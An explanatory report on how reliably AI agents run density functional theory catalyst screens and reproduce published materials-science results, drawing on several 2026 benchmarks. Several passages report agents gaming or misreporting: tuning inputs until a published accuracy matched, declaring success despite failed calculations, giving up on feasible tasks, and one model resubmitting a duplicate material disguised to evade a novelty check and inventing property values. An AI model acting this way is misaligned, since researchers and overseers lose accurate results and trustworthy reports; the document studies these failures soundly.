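# The reliability of AI agents that run computational screens for catalysts and other materials

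## What a catalyst screen computes and which steps an agent takes over

A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction without being consumed. The reactions that would store renewable energy as fuel, especially splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen, work best with catalysts made from scarce metals such as platinum and iridium, so chemists are looking for cheaper materials. Much of the search happens on computers. A computational screen takes a list of candidate materials, calculates for each a number that tends to correlate with catalytic activity, and selects the best few for closer study and eventually laboratory testing.

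AI agents have begun to run such screens. An agent is a large language model that works toward a goal by calling tools, reading their output and choosing the next step. The software around the model (its tools, instructions, memory and enforced checks) is called the harness. With a suitable harness, an agent can set up quantum-mechanical simulations, run hundreds of them and rank the candidates with little supervision. Some of the results look plausible but are wrong, and knowing what the simulations compute helps explain why.

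### How density functional theory arrives at an energy

Almost every number in a screen comes from density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method for computing the energy of an arrangement of atoms. The user gives the program the elements and the positions of the nuclei, and it returns the total energy and the force on each atom. Tracking every electron separately would take far too much computation for a hundred atoms, so DFT relies on the electron density, which is how thickly the electrons are spread at each point in space. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that, in the state of lowest energy, this density alone determines the energy.

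The program finds the electron density with a self-consistent loop. It guesses a density, works out the potential that an electron would feel in it, solves the equations for electrons moving in that potential, and gets a new density from the solution. It repeats these steps from the new density until another round changes the energy by less than a set tolerance, often 0.0001 electronvolts (eV, the field's unit of energy), at which point the calculation has converged. Someone has to make several choices before the loop can start.

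The functional is the formula that turns an electron density into an energy. Nobody knows the exact form of the part that covers the subtler quantum effects between electrons, so physicists use approximations such as PBE and RPBE. Different functionals give different energies for the same atoms, and extra computer time does not remove the difference.

The energy cutoff and the k-point mesh control numerical precision. Programs for crystals build the electrons' wavefunctions out of plane waves, and the cutoff sets the shortest wavelength they include. Because a crystal repeats endlessly, the program samples the electron states on a grid, the k-point mesh, instead of computing all of them. A higher cutoff or a denser mesh takes more computing time. *Automated optimization of convergence parameters in plane wave density functional theory calculations* (2021) treats these as the two most relevant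 convergence parameters and shows that at a low cutoff of 260 eV, the error in the energy varied strongly with the volume of the crystal. An error that varies this way does not cancel out when structures are compared, as a constant error would.

The inner electrons of an atom take hardly any part in bonding, so to reduce computation the program replaces them and the nucleus with a smoother effective potential, called a pseudopotential, which it reads from one file per element. Total energies computed with different sets of files are not comparable.

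*WhereWulff* (Sanspeur, Heras-Domingo and colleagues, 2023), a scripted workflow for oxide surfaces, used typical settings, namely the PBE functional, a cutoff of 500 eV and a mesh with more points for smaller cells. It also added a correction for cobalt, whose electrons interact too strongly for PBE to describe well.

The calculation so far gives the energy of atoms in fixed positions. The atoms in a starting structure are only roughly in place, so the program next relaxes them. It moves each atom a little along the force on it, runs the self-consistent loop again, and repeats until the forces nearly vanish. Zitnick, Chanussot and colleagues (2020) say in *An Introduction to Electrocatalyst Design using Machine Learning for Renewable Energy Storage* that a relaxation usually takes 50 to 400 rounds and hours to weeks, and that 20 to 50 percent of relaxations fail for the kind of surface a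 screen needs. Relaxation finds a nearby energy minimum, which may not be the lowest one. The final structure may also not be the one the user intended, since a molecule can drift off the surface during relaxation.

### The adsorption energy

Reactions on a solid catalyst happen at its surface. A simulation represents the surface by a slab, a thin slice of crystal that repeats sideways, and places on it an adsorbate, the atom or molecule that binds there. The quantity of interest is the adsorption energy:

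E(adsorption) = E(slab with adsorbate) − E(bare slab) − E(free molecule)

A more negative adsorption energy means stronger binding. A molecule can sit in many places on a slab, so the relevant energy is the lowest over all placements. A good catalyst binds its intermediates neither too strongly nor too weakly. In an example from Zitnick and colleagues, nickel and iron bind oxygen too strongly, silver and gold barely bind it, and platinum is close to the best value. Adsorption energy can serve as a proxy for reaction speed because it rises and falls roughly with the reaction's energy barrier.

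The adsorption energy is a small difference between large totals. *Catalyst-Agent* (Chandrasekhar, Ock and Barati Farimani, 2026) gives the totals for one case, a hydroxyl group (OH) on cobalt aluminate: −731.574 eV for the slab with OH, −722.016 eV for the bare slab and −10.681 eV for the free-molecule reference. Subtracting the last two from the first leaves an adsorption energy of 1.123 eV. An error of 0.03% in one of the slab totals would change that result by 0.2 eV, the full width of the range the paper's system accepts as a hit.

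Subtracting the total energies of the two slabs works because most of the error is common to both and cancels. The errors cancel only if every calculation uses the same functional, cutoff and pseudopotentials, and an equivalent k-point mesh. If an agent changes one of these partway through a screen, the errors no longer cancel, but the result still looks like an ordinary number.

Competent people also make different choices. In *Adsorption energies are necessary but not sufficient to identify good catalysts*, Chatterjee, Davis and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by recomputing the adsorption energies of hydrogen on nine metals and of oxygen-containing adsorbates on four oxides, while varying six settings within ranges from the literature. They also examined the scatter from the choice of site, coverage and surface termination. They estimated an uncertainty of at least 0.3 eV for a single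 hydrogen value and at least 0.5 eV for an oxygen-containing one.

### Where machine-learned potentials replace DFT

A machine-learned potential is a model trained on DFT results to predict energies and forces directly from the positions of the atoms. During a relaxation, it replaces the self-consistent loop. Such potentials are popular because DFT is too slow for large screens. Choosing up to three of forty metals gives about 10,000 combinations, even before varying the proportions, and Zitnick and colleagues estimate that each catalyst needs some 1,000 simulations to cover the surfaces, sites and adsorbates.

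AdsorbML, a common procedure of this kind, tries many placements of the adsorbate and relaxes each with a learned potential. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite 87 percent agreement with full DFT at 2,000 times the speed. But the original procedure ends with a DFT calculation on the lowest-energy structures found with the potential. Catalyst-Agent's screening loop omits that calculation, so the 87 percent figure does not apply to it.

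With a learned potential, the user does not have to choose a cutoff or mesh, but the results still carry the errors of the functional used to compute the training data. Failures are also harder to notice. A DFT run on an unphysical structure often fails to converge, and the log records this, whereas a learned potential will return an energy for almost any arrangement of atoms, including arrangements unlike any in its training data.

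### A clean example: oxygen evolution

The harder half of water splitting is the oxygen evolution reaction, which turns two water molecules into one oxygen molecule and releases four electrons, one at a time. In the usual mechanism the surface holds OH after the first step, a single O after the second and OOH after the third; in the fourth, the oxygen molecule leaves. Write G(OH), G(O) and G(OOH) for the free energies of these intermediates relative to water. Each is an adsorption energy plus a correction for vibrations and entropy, which most screens take as one constant per adsorbate. The whole reaction costs 4.92 eV on any catalyst, so the last step gets whatever the others have left. With G(OH) = 0.9, G(O) = 2.5 and G(OOH) = 4.1 eV:

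| Step | Formula | Energy (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| Water to OH | G(OH) | 0.90 |
| OH to O | G(O) − G(OH) | 1.60 |
| O to OOH | G(OOH) − G(O) | 1.60 |
| OOH to oxygen gas | 4.92 − G(OOH) | 0.82 |

Each step releases one electron, so a voltage on the electrode lowers all four by the same amount. No step runs uphill once the voltage covers the largest of them, here 1.60 V. A perfect catalyst would divide the 4.92 eV into four equal steps and need only 1.23 V. The overpotential is the excess over that minimum:

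overpotential = (largest step ÷ electron charge) − 1.23 V = 1.60 V − 1.23 V = 0.37 V

According to *The role of metastability in enhancing water-oxidation activity* (2018), the energies of OH and OOH differ by about 3.2 eV on metals and oxides alike, whatever the site. The second and third steps together must cover this difference, so the larger of the two is at least 1.6 eV, which limits ordinary surfaces to an overpotential of at least 0.37 V. If a screen reports a value far below that, either the surface is an exception to this robust rule or the result is wrong.

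Chatterjee and colleagues give an overpotential of about 0.4 V for the best known catalysts, the oxides of iridium and ruthenium, with energies of roughly 1.23, 2.83 and 4.43 eV for the three intermediates. Each of these energies is 0.33 eV above the value in the table, but the overpotential is still 0.37 V because a shift common to all three does not change the two largest steps. But an error in just one of the three can make a poor catalyst look like a good one.

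### What a script did and what an agent decides

Automation in this field is older than agents. In *Convergence and machine learning predictions of Monkhorst-Pack k-points*, Choudhary and Tavazza (2018) describe a script that found converged settings for more than 30,000 materials. The WhereWulff workflow went from a bulk crystal to an overpotential. On its two test materials, it cut the number of DFT calculations from about 240 to 132 by dropping unstable surfaces, and it handled 180 resubmissions of jobs that needed more than the cluster's 48-hour limit. Because a script makes the same decision every time, Sanspeur and colleagues could also set up an automatic test on iridium oxide that compares the workflow's output with stored answers whenever someone wants to add a feature.

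Here is a screen in order, first as WhereWulff runs it and then as Catalyst-Agent does.

| Step | WhereWulff, a fixed script | Catalyst-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose candidates | The user supplies one crystal | The agent picks materials from a literature search, databases, supplied files and its own ideas |
| Build slabs | Code cuts every distinct surface up to a set limit and keeps the stable ones | The agent picks the surfaces and may strain them, swap atoms or remove them; code does the cutting |
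| Place adsorbates | Code finds sites and turns the molecule in 90-degree steps | Code generates 5 placements, then 30 for shortlisted materials |
| Relax | DFT, with automatic restarts | A learned potential, with fixed tolerances |
| Compute energies | Code derives the four reaction steps | Code returns the lowest valid adsorption energy |
| Rank | Code computes the overpotential for each surface | The agent compares the value with a target range, then accepts, modifies or drops the material |
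| Report | Code writes to a database | Code saves the results; the agent writes up its observations and reasoning |

Code still handles the steps in the middle of the table (placing, relaxing and subtracting). The agent now decides what to compute and interprets the result, the steps at either end that a person used to do. Hu and Wang (2026) draw a similar line in *Computational materials agents*, a review of the field. They write that established workflow systems already execute predefined procedures and record their provenance, but that designing and adapting those procedures still takes expert judgment. They also stress that a calculation can run without justifying the conclusion drawn from it.

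Other systems divide the work differently. Several that Hu and Wang review run DFT programs directly, so the language model also writes input files and revises settings after a failed run. In *AdsMind* (2026), language models also propose where the molecule should sit, then revise their proposals based on the relaxed result. *Autocata* (2026) adds generative models, which can propose structures that aren't in any database. The structured mode in *El Agente Potente* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) has the strictest division. The language model only plans and routes the work, while fixed Python code does the computing and validation. A separate coding agent handles requests that this mode can't.

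Someone judging a screen should ask early which steps use fixed components and which use a language model, because this shows where to look for errors. A fixed component tends to repeat its mistake on every material, while a language model may make a mistake on one material and not on the next.

### Catalyst-Agent and its success rate

Catalyst-Agent runs on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, inside a command-line coding environment. Its five tool servers search the literature, fetch crystal structures from public databases, read the user's structure files, modify surfaces, and compute adsorption energies with AdsorbML and UMA, a learned potential from Meta. The user starts a campaign with a paragraph of plain English that names the reaction, the adsorbate, the target range and the order of work. The harness fixes the numerical settings and discards relaxed structures in which the adsorbate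 has detached, broken apart or rebuilt the surface. Each surface takes 8 to 12 minutes on one graphics processor, and the log published by Chandrasekhar and colleagues records a total of $207 in language model fees.

In one of their cases, the agent was aiming for an OH adsorption energy between 0.9 and 1.1 eV for oxygen reduction, the fuel-cell reaction that is the reverse of oxygen evolution. Cobalt gallate had a computed energy of 1.110 eV. The agent replaced a gallium atom with aluminium and compressed the surface by 2 percent, which gave 1.218 eV. Compression alone gave 1.201 eV. The agent then stretched the surface by 2 percent instead, got 1.058 eV and recorded a success.

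Along the way the agent called the original binding too strong, although a positive 1.11 eV means weak binding. Chandrasekhar and colleagues point out this error and conclude that the agent reached its result by tracking the number, without a consistent physical picture. The 0.05 eV improvement is also about as large as the average error of this version of UMA against DFT on a standard test (0.05 to 0.07 eV), and a tenth of the 0.5 eV uncertainty that Chatterjee and colleagues give for adsorbates of this kind.

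Across the three campaigns, 41 percent of 82 materials met the target for oxygen reduction, 33 percent of 52 for nitrogen reduction and 38 percent of 13 for carbon dioxide reduction. The criterion is generous, because a material counts as a success if at least one version of it, on at least one surface, falls in the target range. On cobalt aluminate, the OH adsorption energy ranged from +1.12 eV on one surface to −4.68 eV on another, so a material with five surfaces and several modifications has many chances to fall in a narrow range. The surface that meets the target may not be one that real particles of the material expose.

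When Chandrasekhar and colleagues picked both materials and modifications at random instead of using the agent's choices, the success rate for oxygen reduction fell to 13 percent, a drop too large to be explained by chance. The evidence is weaker for the other two reactions. For nitrogen, random picking still succeeded 5 times out of 30, and chance could explain the gap between that and the agent's result. For carbon dioxide, random picking never succeeded, but the agent's candidates came from a database selection that people had filtered by hand, so some of its advantage reflects their work.

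One condition in the nitrogen target also appears to be backwards. It requires the adsorption energy of a nitrogen atom to be higher than that of a nitrogen molecule, which is supposed to favour surfaces that stabilize the atom. But in the paper's sign convention, a higher value means weaker binding. An agent can fully meet a target like this and still find the wrong materials.

The rate doesn't measure whether the hits are good catalysts, or even whether DFT agrees with the learned potential. Chandrasekhar and colleagues checked three materials with DFT, and two passed. The third, Sn₃Sc, is one of their five carbon dioxide candidates. The learned potential gave it a carbon monoxide adsorption energy of −0.727 eV, but DFT gave −0.848 eV, outside the allowed range of −0.82 to −0.52 eV. Three materials are too few to estimate an error rate, but the learned potential put some of the unchecked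 hits much closer to the limit than Sn₃Sc. Tl₃La, for example, needed at least 0.33 eV for hydrogen and reached 0.3315 eV after a 5 percent compression.

Good scores are also common. Chatterjee and colleagues took 2,402 surfaces from OC20, a large public dataset of randomly drawn materials, and found that 37 percent looked like ideal catalysts for hydrogen evolution within the 0.3 eV uncertainty. Some of these were sodium, potassium and calcium, which react violently with water. Catalyst-Agent screened for a different reaction and used a range of a different width, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But a hit rate of about a third does not show discovery on its own, and without a random baseline, a screen's hit rate is weak evidence about the agent.

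### The kinds of error

Any of the following errors can be silent, meaning that the run still finishes and its output looks plausible.

- Unsuitable settings: the cutoff, mesh, functional or pseudopotentials do not fit the material, or differ between energies that belong to one subtraction.
- Anomalous configurations: the relaxed structure is no longer the intended one.
- Bad energies: a value that is unconverged or physically impossible enters the ranking.
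- Lost results: a job fails, or finishes without the agent reading it, and the ranking goes ahead anyway.
- Numbers without a source: the report gives a value that no calculation produced.
- Unsupported conclusions: the numbers are right and the claim does not follow from them.

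## How accurately agents reproduce known results

Two studies from the spring of 2026 tested an AI agent on materials simulations whose results were already published. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code, the company's command-line harness for programming. The agent succeeded on about half of its tasks in the first study. In the second, three quarters of its numbers were within 5 percent of the published values, and the median deviation was below 1 percent. Because the model and harness were the same, the difference must come from the tasks, the instructions or the scoring.

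### AutoMat: 85 claims chosen by experts

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoMat, a benchmark of 85 claims from ten papers that use DFT, molecular dynamics, dislocation simulations or machine learning. One claim is that two defects in a lead-based perovskite have formation energies of 6.1 and 1.3 eV. Checking it requires DFT calculations on a block of 360 atoms.

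For each claim, doctoral students and postdocs from the relevant fields wrote out the procedure step by step, using information from the paper's original authors. The agent gets the claim, the paper and sometimes code or data, but not this procedure. It has up to 72 hours on a 96-core machine to produce evidence for or against the claim. A second language model, the evaluator, then compares the agent's files and logs with the expert procedure and grades the attempt from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as a success.

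Claude Code with Opus 4.6 did best of the five settings, at 53 percent. Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, did worst with GPT-5.4, at 23 percent. Huang and colleagues' project page lists the other three settings at 28 to 39 percent, but its figures are still from the first version and differ slightly from the current ones.

Success depended heavily on what the agent started with. For 41 of the claims, it received the code, trained models or data used in the original work, and the settings succeeded on 37 to 71 percent. For 11 claims, it received the finished simulation output and only had to interpret it, yet no setting got more than 5 right. For the other 33, the agent had to rebuild the workflow from the text of the paper, with at most a few templates or examples. Four of the five settings almost never succeeded at this. The revised totals imply that the fifth, Opus 4.6, succeeded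 on about a third of these claims, although the first version reported only 8 percent.

According to the project's DFT specialists, the text of a paper is a poor starting point because it usually leaves out details needed to repeat the calculation. The same input file in the same software environment gives exactly the same DFT result, but papers rarely include input files or list every setting, because researchers assume that readers know the usual choices. In a side experiment that supports this explanation, Huang and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the papers and files but did not let it run anything. It identified the expected result for 73 of the 85 claims. For 28 claims, it could not specify the method and parameters needed to check them, even though it interpreted them correctly.

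The evaluator also labelled what went wrong in each run. The table gives the percentage of all runs with each label. A run can have more than one label.

| Setting | Incomplete procedure | Wrong method | Execution failure | Overconfident assessment | Circular reasoning | Oversimplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 47 | 19 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 31 | 29 | 20 | 9 | 12 |
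| Purpose-built harness, Sonnet 4.6 | 59 | 29 | 40 | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Code, Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 32 | 26 | 21 | 22 | 5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66 | 20 | 16 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

A procedure is incomplete if the agent skipped a necessary step, such as a relaxation. A method is wrong if the agent used, for example, unsuitable pseudopotentials or the wrong units. An assessment is overconfident if the agent declared success despite large errors or failed calculations. Reasoning is circular if the agent copied values from the paper into its own code or tuned parameters until it got the published number.

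Missing steps and crashed jobs are fairly easy to notice afterwards. Overconfident and circular runs do more damage in a screen because they end with a finished report and a plausible number. The purpose-built harness, which made the model plan first and then ran the steps with fixed code, roughly halved overconfident assessments compared with the same model in Claude Code, but execution failures increased and the overall result was no better. The percentages are rough, because when experts labelled 73 of the runs themselves, they and the evaluator shared at least one label (or agreed that there was none) in only 69 percent of cases. Agreement was lowest for the Codex and Kimi runs.

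Some runs failed because the agent gave up too early. In one, the agent correctly noticed that the supplied input files described a missing ion moving through a crystal, while the claim was about an extra ion. It then declared the task infeasible after less than nine minutes, without building the structures it needed. In another, it assumed that the pseudopotential files for caesium and lead must have the same version number as the one for bromine, so it tried to download files that do not exist and reported that the calculation could not be done.

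A third run passed but is more worrying. The agent was checking a claim that a machine-learning model predicts the phases of certain alloys with about 89 percent accuracy within a given temperature window. It had not identified which of the model's inputs was the temperature, so it guessed one, tried several ranges and kept the combination that came closest to the published accuracy. The result was 88.94 percent, but the input it had chosen was not the temperature. The evaluator noted the flaw and still gave the run a passing grade of 4 out of 5.

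To check the evaluator, experts graded 40 runs without seeing its grades or the agent's own conclusions. Agreement between the experts and the evaluator, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match), was 0.69, and 0.59 for claims that the agent had to rebuild from the paper. When they disagreed, the evaluator was usually stricter. The experts passed 15 of the 40 runs, and the evaluator passed 13 of those 15 and no others, so the true success rates may be a little higher than the published ones. However, the experts weren't fully independent, because each graded attempts to reproduce their own paper. *CompMat-Bench* (2026), which has 94 tasks from 15 studies, grades by fixed rules instead of using a language model as judge.

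### A test on 111 published papers

The second study, *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (Huang, 2026), is by a different Huang, at Princeton. It used 111 open-access papers from 2010 to 2024 whose main tool was Quantum ESPRESSO, a widely used open-source DFT program. A fresh agent read each paper, listed the results it would try to reproduce, ran the calculations on a 12-core workstation and wrote a verdict with the published value, its own value and the deviation. The guideline was 2 to 4 hours per paper.

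Across 571 numerical claims, 75.8 percent of the agents' values were within 5 percent of the published value, and 83.2 percent were within 10 percent. The median deviation was 0.9 percent. Agents were most accurate on lattice constants, the edge lengths of a crystal's repeating unit, where 62 of 63 values were within 5 percent and the median deviation was 0.25 percent.

An error of a quarter of a percent in a lattice constant hardly matters for a catalyst screen. When Catalyst-Agent stretched or compressed its cobalt gallate surface by 2 percent, eight times as much, the OH adsorption energy changed by only 0.05 to 0.09 eV. But a 5 percent tolerance is loose for energies. In the oxygen evolution example with G(O) = 2.5 eV, a value 5 percent too low would raise the step from O to OOH from 1.60 to about 1.73 eV and the overpotential from 0.37 to 0.50 V, which could remove a good catalyst from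 the list.

The chance of an error also grows with the number of quantities a result depends on. On average, Huang's claims had a one-in-six chance of deviating by more than 10 percent. An overpotential depends on three adsorption energies. If each had that same chance, and the errors were independent, 42 percent of overpotentials would contain at least one such error. Errors on the same surface tend to have a common cause, so the real share is probably lower, but it will still be higher than for a single energy.

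### Why the two results differ

| | AutoMat | Huang's 111 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the claims | Experts | The agent |
| A claim the agent declines | Counts as a failure | Drops out of the score |
| Who judges the run | A separate model with the expert procedure | The agent, in its own verdict |
| What counts as success | A faithful method and an accurate result | A number close to the published one |
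| Extra guidance | A short prompt | The prompt plus some 800 lines of notes on the software and pseudopotentials |
| Computing time | Up to 72 hours | About 2 to 4 hours |

The choice of claims probably matters most. Huang's agents chose which claims to attempt, and could narrow that choice in the final verdict, after seeing how the calculations had gone. They ended up with about five numbers per paper. Under these rules, the two AutoMat runs in which the agent gave up would not have lowered its score, because it could have declared the claims out of scope. An agent with only a few hours on a workstation would also have an obvious reason to leave out a defect calculation on 360 atoms. So the 75.8 percent is the agents' success rate on the things they chose to attempt. The rate would probably be lower on a fixed list of calculations.

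The claims also differed in how many steps they took to reproduce. A lattice constant takes one relaxation of a small crystal, and Quantum ESPRESSO users have written at length about the settings. Many AutoMat claims need a chain of steps, and a wrong choice at any step spoils the result.

Measured accuracy also depends on how runs are scored. A test of closeness to the published number would have passed the run that used the wrong temperature input, because its result deviated by less than 0.1 percent. On Huang's strictest measure, which requires every claim the agent attempted in a paper to match within a tolerance the agent set itself, only 6 of the 111 papers passed. In about 85 percent of papers, the agent reproduced the physics but its numbers were slightly off.

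The notes also helped, at least in keeping the agents from giving up. In early runs, Huang's agents often concluded that Quantum ESPRESSO could not do a calculation that it can do. Huang repeated 15 papers with two added files of notes and a rule that the agent must consult them before declaring anything impossible. The agent stopped making this mistake, and it attempted vibrational calculations on five papers, up from three. The test was small, but it suggests that a few pages of instructions would lower AutoMat's failure rate.

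In a real screen, as under AutoMat's rules, the user decides what to compute and a missing result is a loss. But most individual steps of a screen are short, standard calculations, like those behind Huang's claims, and a good agent is usually accurate on them.

### Newer models

Both studies used models that their makers have since replaced. *DFT-Agent Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two later models, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on Quantum ESPRESSO tasks for which the researchers had computed the reference values themselves. They ran each model in a nearly bare harness with four generic tools and in an engineered harness with input checks, notes on the physics and a step that verifies the run before submission. Scores range from 0 to 1 and include partial credit, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the model got 90% of the tasks right.

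| Task | Bare harness | Engineered harness |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation, simple solids | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Energy against volume, simple solids | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Electron energy levels, simple solids | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Relaxation, magnetic materials | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Electron energy levels, magnetic materials | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Elastic constants, Opus 4.8 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Elastic constants, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.18 | 0.40 |

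Consistent with the earlier results, relaxing a simple crystal is nearly a solved task, and scores fall as tasks require more steps or the electrons get harder to describe. To calculate elastic constants, which measure how a crystal resists being deformed, an agent must relax the structure, make a set of strained copies, compute the stress in each and fit the results. Many oxide catalysts contain magnetic metals such as cobalt, iron or nickel, so the rows for magnetic materials are more relevant to a catalyst screen.

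These scores somewhat overstate the agents' performance, because for some entries Liu and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. On a fixed set of 100 tasks with no such selection for either harness, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.71 in the bare harness and 0.88 in the engineered one. Scores also vary a lot between runs, and a screen normally includes one attempt per material. Over repeated attempts at the same electron-level task, the standard deviation averaged 0.15, larger than most differences in the table.

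DeepSeek V4 Pro scored low in the bare harness because it wrote its own code for the fit and got the sign convention for stress wrong, so its elastic constants had the right magnitudes but the wrong signs. Errors like this are bad for a screen because they repeat on every material, but they are easy to catch. A stable crystal can't have negative stiffness along its own axes, so a one-line check on the sign would have found this one.

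A separate check tested whether the required calculations had actually finished. Twenty-six runs, about 1.6 percent, failed it, and 20 of those had answers that looked right. Some of the failures were clerical. In six runs with perfect scores, the agent had named the wrong log file.

High scores on Quantum ESPRESSO may not carry over to less common software. *LatticeMind* (2026) includes 44 test cases in RESCU, another DFT program, and models prompted directly, without the LatticeMind harness, failed almost all of them. The RESCU cases are also scored differently, requiring particular calculation stages and output files, so the size of the gap in scores is not very informative. Small models that run on a local machine can also fail without an error message. One of the silent failures listed in *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) is that prompts lose their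 opening part, so the model works without some of its instructions.

### When the reference value is wrong

When an agent's result differs from the published number, the published number may be wrong. One of Huang's papers, on single layers of tungsten disulfide, reports a calculated splitting between two electron energy levels of 571 meV (thousandths of an eV). The agent got 429 meV. The agent was probably right, because experiments on tungsten disulfide give 400 to 410 meV, and the agent's value for the same quantity in molybdenum disulfide was within 2 percent of the paper's. The 5 percent criterion still counts the tungsten disulfide result as a miss.

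Liu and colleagues found a similar case in their own benchmark. Their reference structure for cobalt oxide came from a plain PBE calculation, which distorts the crystal artificially because PBE describes cobalt's electrons badly. The agent scored zero because it declined to submit the distorted structure, although that decision was physically sound.

Huang found that agents raised concerns about 47 of the 111 papers they were reproducing (42 percent), although the prompt didn't ask for any. By Huang's coding, 85 of the 88 concerns came up only after the agent had run a calculation. One exception was an adsorption energy of 142 rydbergs (about 1,900 eV) for phosgene on a carbon nanotube, which the agent noticed while reading a paper that had passed human review. This value is thousands of times too large for a molecule on a surface.

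When language models recoded the 88 cases without knowing the original labels, the share in which the concern emerged from running calculations fell from 85 of 88 to 71.6 percent. In many cases the agent had already voiced the concern in its reading notes, and the calculation only put a number on it. The coding also relied on the agents' own verdicts, so it shows when a concern arose but not whether it was correct. Huang ran 12 papers on two separate machines, and the two runs raised overlapping kinds of concern for seven of them. In both codings, most concerns still emerged from running calculations, which is a reason to have an agent recompute a few published values before a screen instead of only reading the papers behind it.

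Huang compared an agent's concerns about one paper with those of its human referees. The paper, published in *Nature Communications* in 2016, predicted that transistors made from single layers of arsenic or antimony would perform well even at a gate length of 5 nanometres. Huang and an agent first spent about a week getting the original simulation software to work. A second agent, with no access to the referee reports, then listed 14 concerns. Two closely matched points the referees had raised, two matched loosely, and ten were new.

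The new concerns included both of those that threatened the 5-nanometre result. The paper had assumed that the transistor's metal contacts have no electrical resistance. According to the agent's final analysis, the prediction holds only if the resistance stays below 31 ohm-micrometres, and the lowest value measured for a contact to such a thin material is 123. The comparison covers only one paper, which Huang selected because an agent could almost complete the reproduction unaided. Referees also do not normally run simulations, so the comparison mostly shows that running them reveals different problems.

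A human reader then found an error in the agent's own write-up. The agent had calculated three vibration frequencies, drawn a straight line through them and reported the negative value where the line ended. But vibrations of this type follow a curve, and the value was negative only because the agent used a straight line. The agent had run all three calculations, so checking that they took place would not have caught the error.

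### Searches without a published answer

In both studies, the agent could see the published value. A large mismatch can prompt the agent to look for its own mistakes, but it can also lead the agent to adjust the method until the numbers agree. A screen of new materials has no published values to check against, so if an agent computes an adsorption energy of 0.4 eV when the correct value is 1.0 eV, nothing on record reveals the error. AutoMat also includes only claims that its experts considered reproducible, so it does not test whether an agent can recognize a false claim. An agent running a screen needs a similar skill to report that none of the candidates is suitable.

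An error rate measured on known results will understate the error rate among a screen's hits. A screen keeps the candidates with the best scores, and a candidate can score well because of a large error in its favor. The hits therefore tend to contain a higher proportion of wrong numbers than the full list.

*Material Discovery Bench*, from the company Discovered Materials, is the closest thing to a public test of an open-ended search. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, search for electrical insulators that conduct heat well enough for use in stacked computer chips. A candidate must be new, be stable against small vibrations, and meet thresholds for thermal conductivity, dielectric constant and stiffness. The company describes the candidates as verified by DFT, and its grader recomputes the thermal properties instead of accepting the model's figures.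 GPT-5.6 Sol came first with an average of 4.0 successful materials per run, and the company counts more than 500 successful materials across all models.

These discoveries are only computational. The company is trying in its laboratory to make one of the materials but reports no finished sample. Each model also had to supply a recipe for making its materials. A language model graded the recipes against criteria written by specialists in thin films, who also reviewed its grading. The grading model rated only one of the 505 recipes from the four models named above as plausible.

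The runs also contained false submissions. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times, describing it with ever larger repeating units so that the novelty check missed the duplicates. In another, it made 15 submissions in a row with invented thermal conductivities, although the instructions asked for measured values only and stated that the grader would recompute them. Discovered Materials could identify the invented values because it had the run logs and a grader that did its own calculations. A research group that takes the agent's final table as its result lacks these safeguards unless it sets them up itself.

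## Why agents carry on past anomalies in their own output

Agents more often get a wrong result by using the number from a real calculation that went wrong than by inventing a value, which is rare. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) divides these systems' errors into benign, loud and silent ones. A benign error is a small deviation that leaves the result valid. A loud error crashes the run or produces something obviously unphysical. A silent error does neither, but the result is still wrong.

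One example comes from molecular dynamics, which simulates moving atoms by repeatedly computing the forces on them and advancing them by a tiny step in time. If the instructions call for steps of 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second) and the agent sets 1 femtosecond, the run takes longer but the result is still good. At 3 femtoseconds the run finishes, but its thermodynamic results are wrong. At 10 it crashes immediately. The agent makes the same kind of mistake each time, and whether anyone notices depends only on its size. In DFT, a cutoff that is somewhat too low can also cause an error that goes unnoticed.

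In some of the cases below, the final number looked fine, but an intermediate result contained a value that a specialist would have questioned. These cases are exceptions to Park and colleagues' claim that silent errors leave no signal in the output and that therefore only someone who inspects the simulation script can catch them.

### Nine runs with the warning in the log

The clearest documented case comes from *CompMat-Bench*. Its tasks come from peer-reviewed studies, nearly all published in early 2026, of magnets, ferroelectrics, layered semiconductors and other solids. None of the tasks is a catalyst screen, but many use the same DFT programs as catalyst screens.

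The expensive simulations in these studies can take days, so the benchmark's developers ran them in advance. In 30 tasks the agent writes the input files for such a simulation, in 29 it analyses the finished output, and in 35 it runs a lighter calculation itself. The agent has one hour per task. Its numerical results must usually be within 10 percent of the reference, and it must meet every check to pass.

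The developers also built eight workflows by chaining three or four steps from the same study. The agent runs every calculation in a workflow itself, within five hours on a 128-core machine, and the grade depends on the final quantities. Each workflow has two prompts, one with full guidance and one without advice on the method. The agents ran each version three times.

| Model | Single tasks passed, full guidance (of 94) | Workflow runs passed, full guidance (of 24) | Workflow runs passed, reduced guidance (of 24) |
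|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92 | not run | not run |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 24 | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 90 | 24 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85 | 22 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84 | 19 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64 | 13 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 62 | 16 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 10 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | not run | not run |

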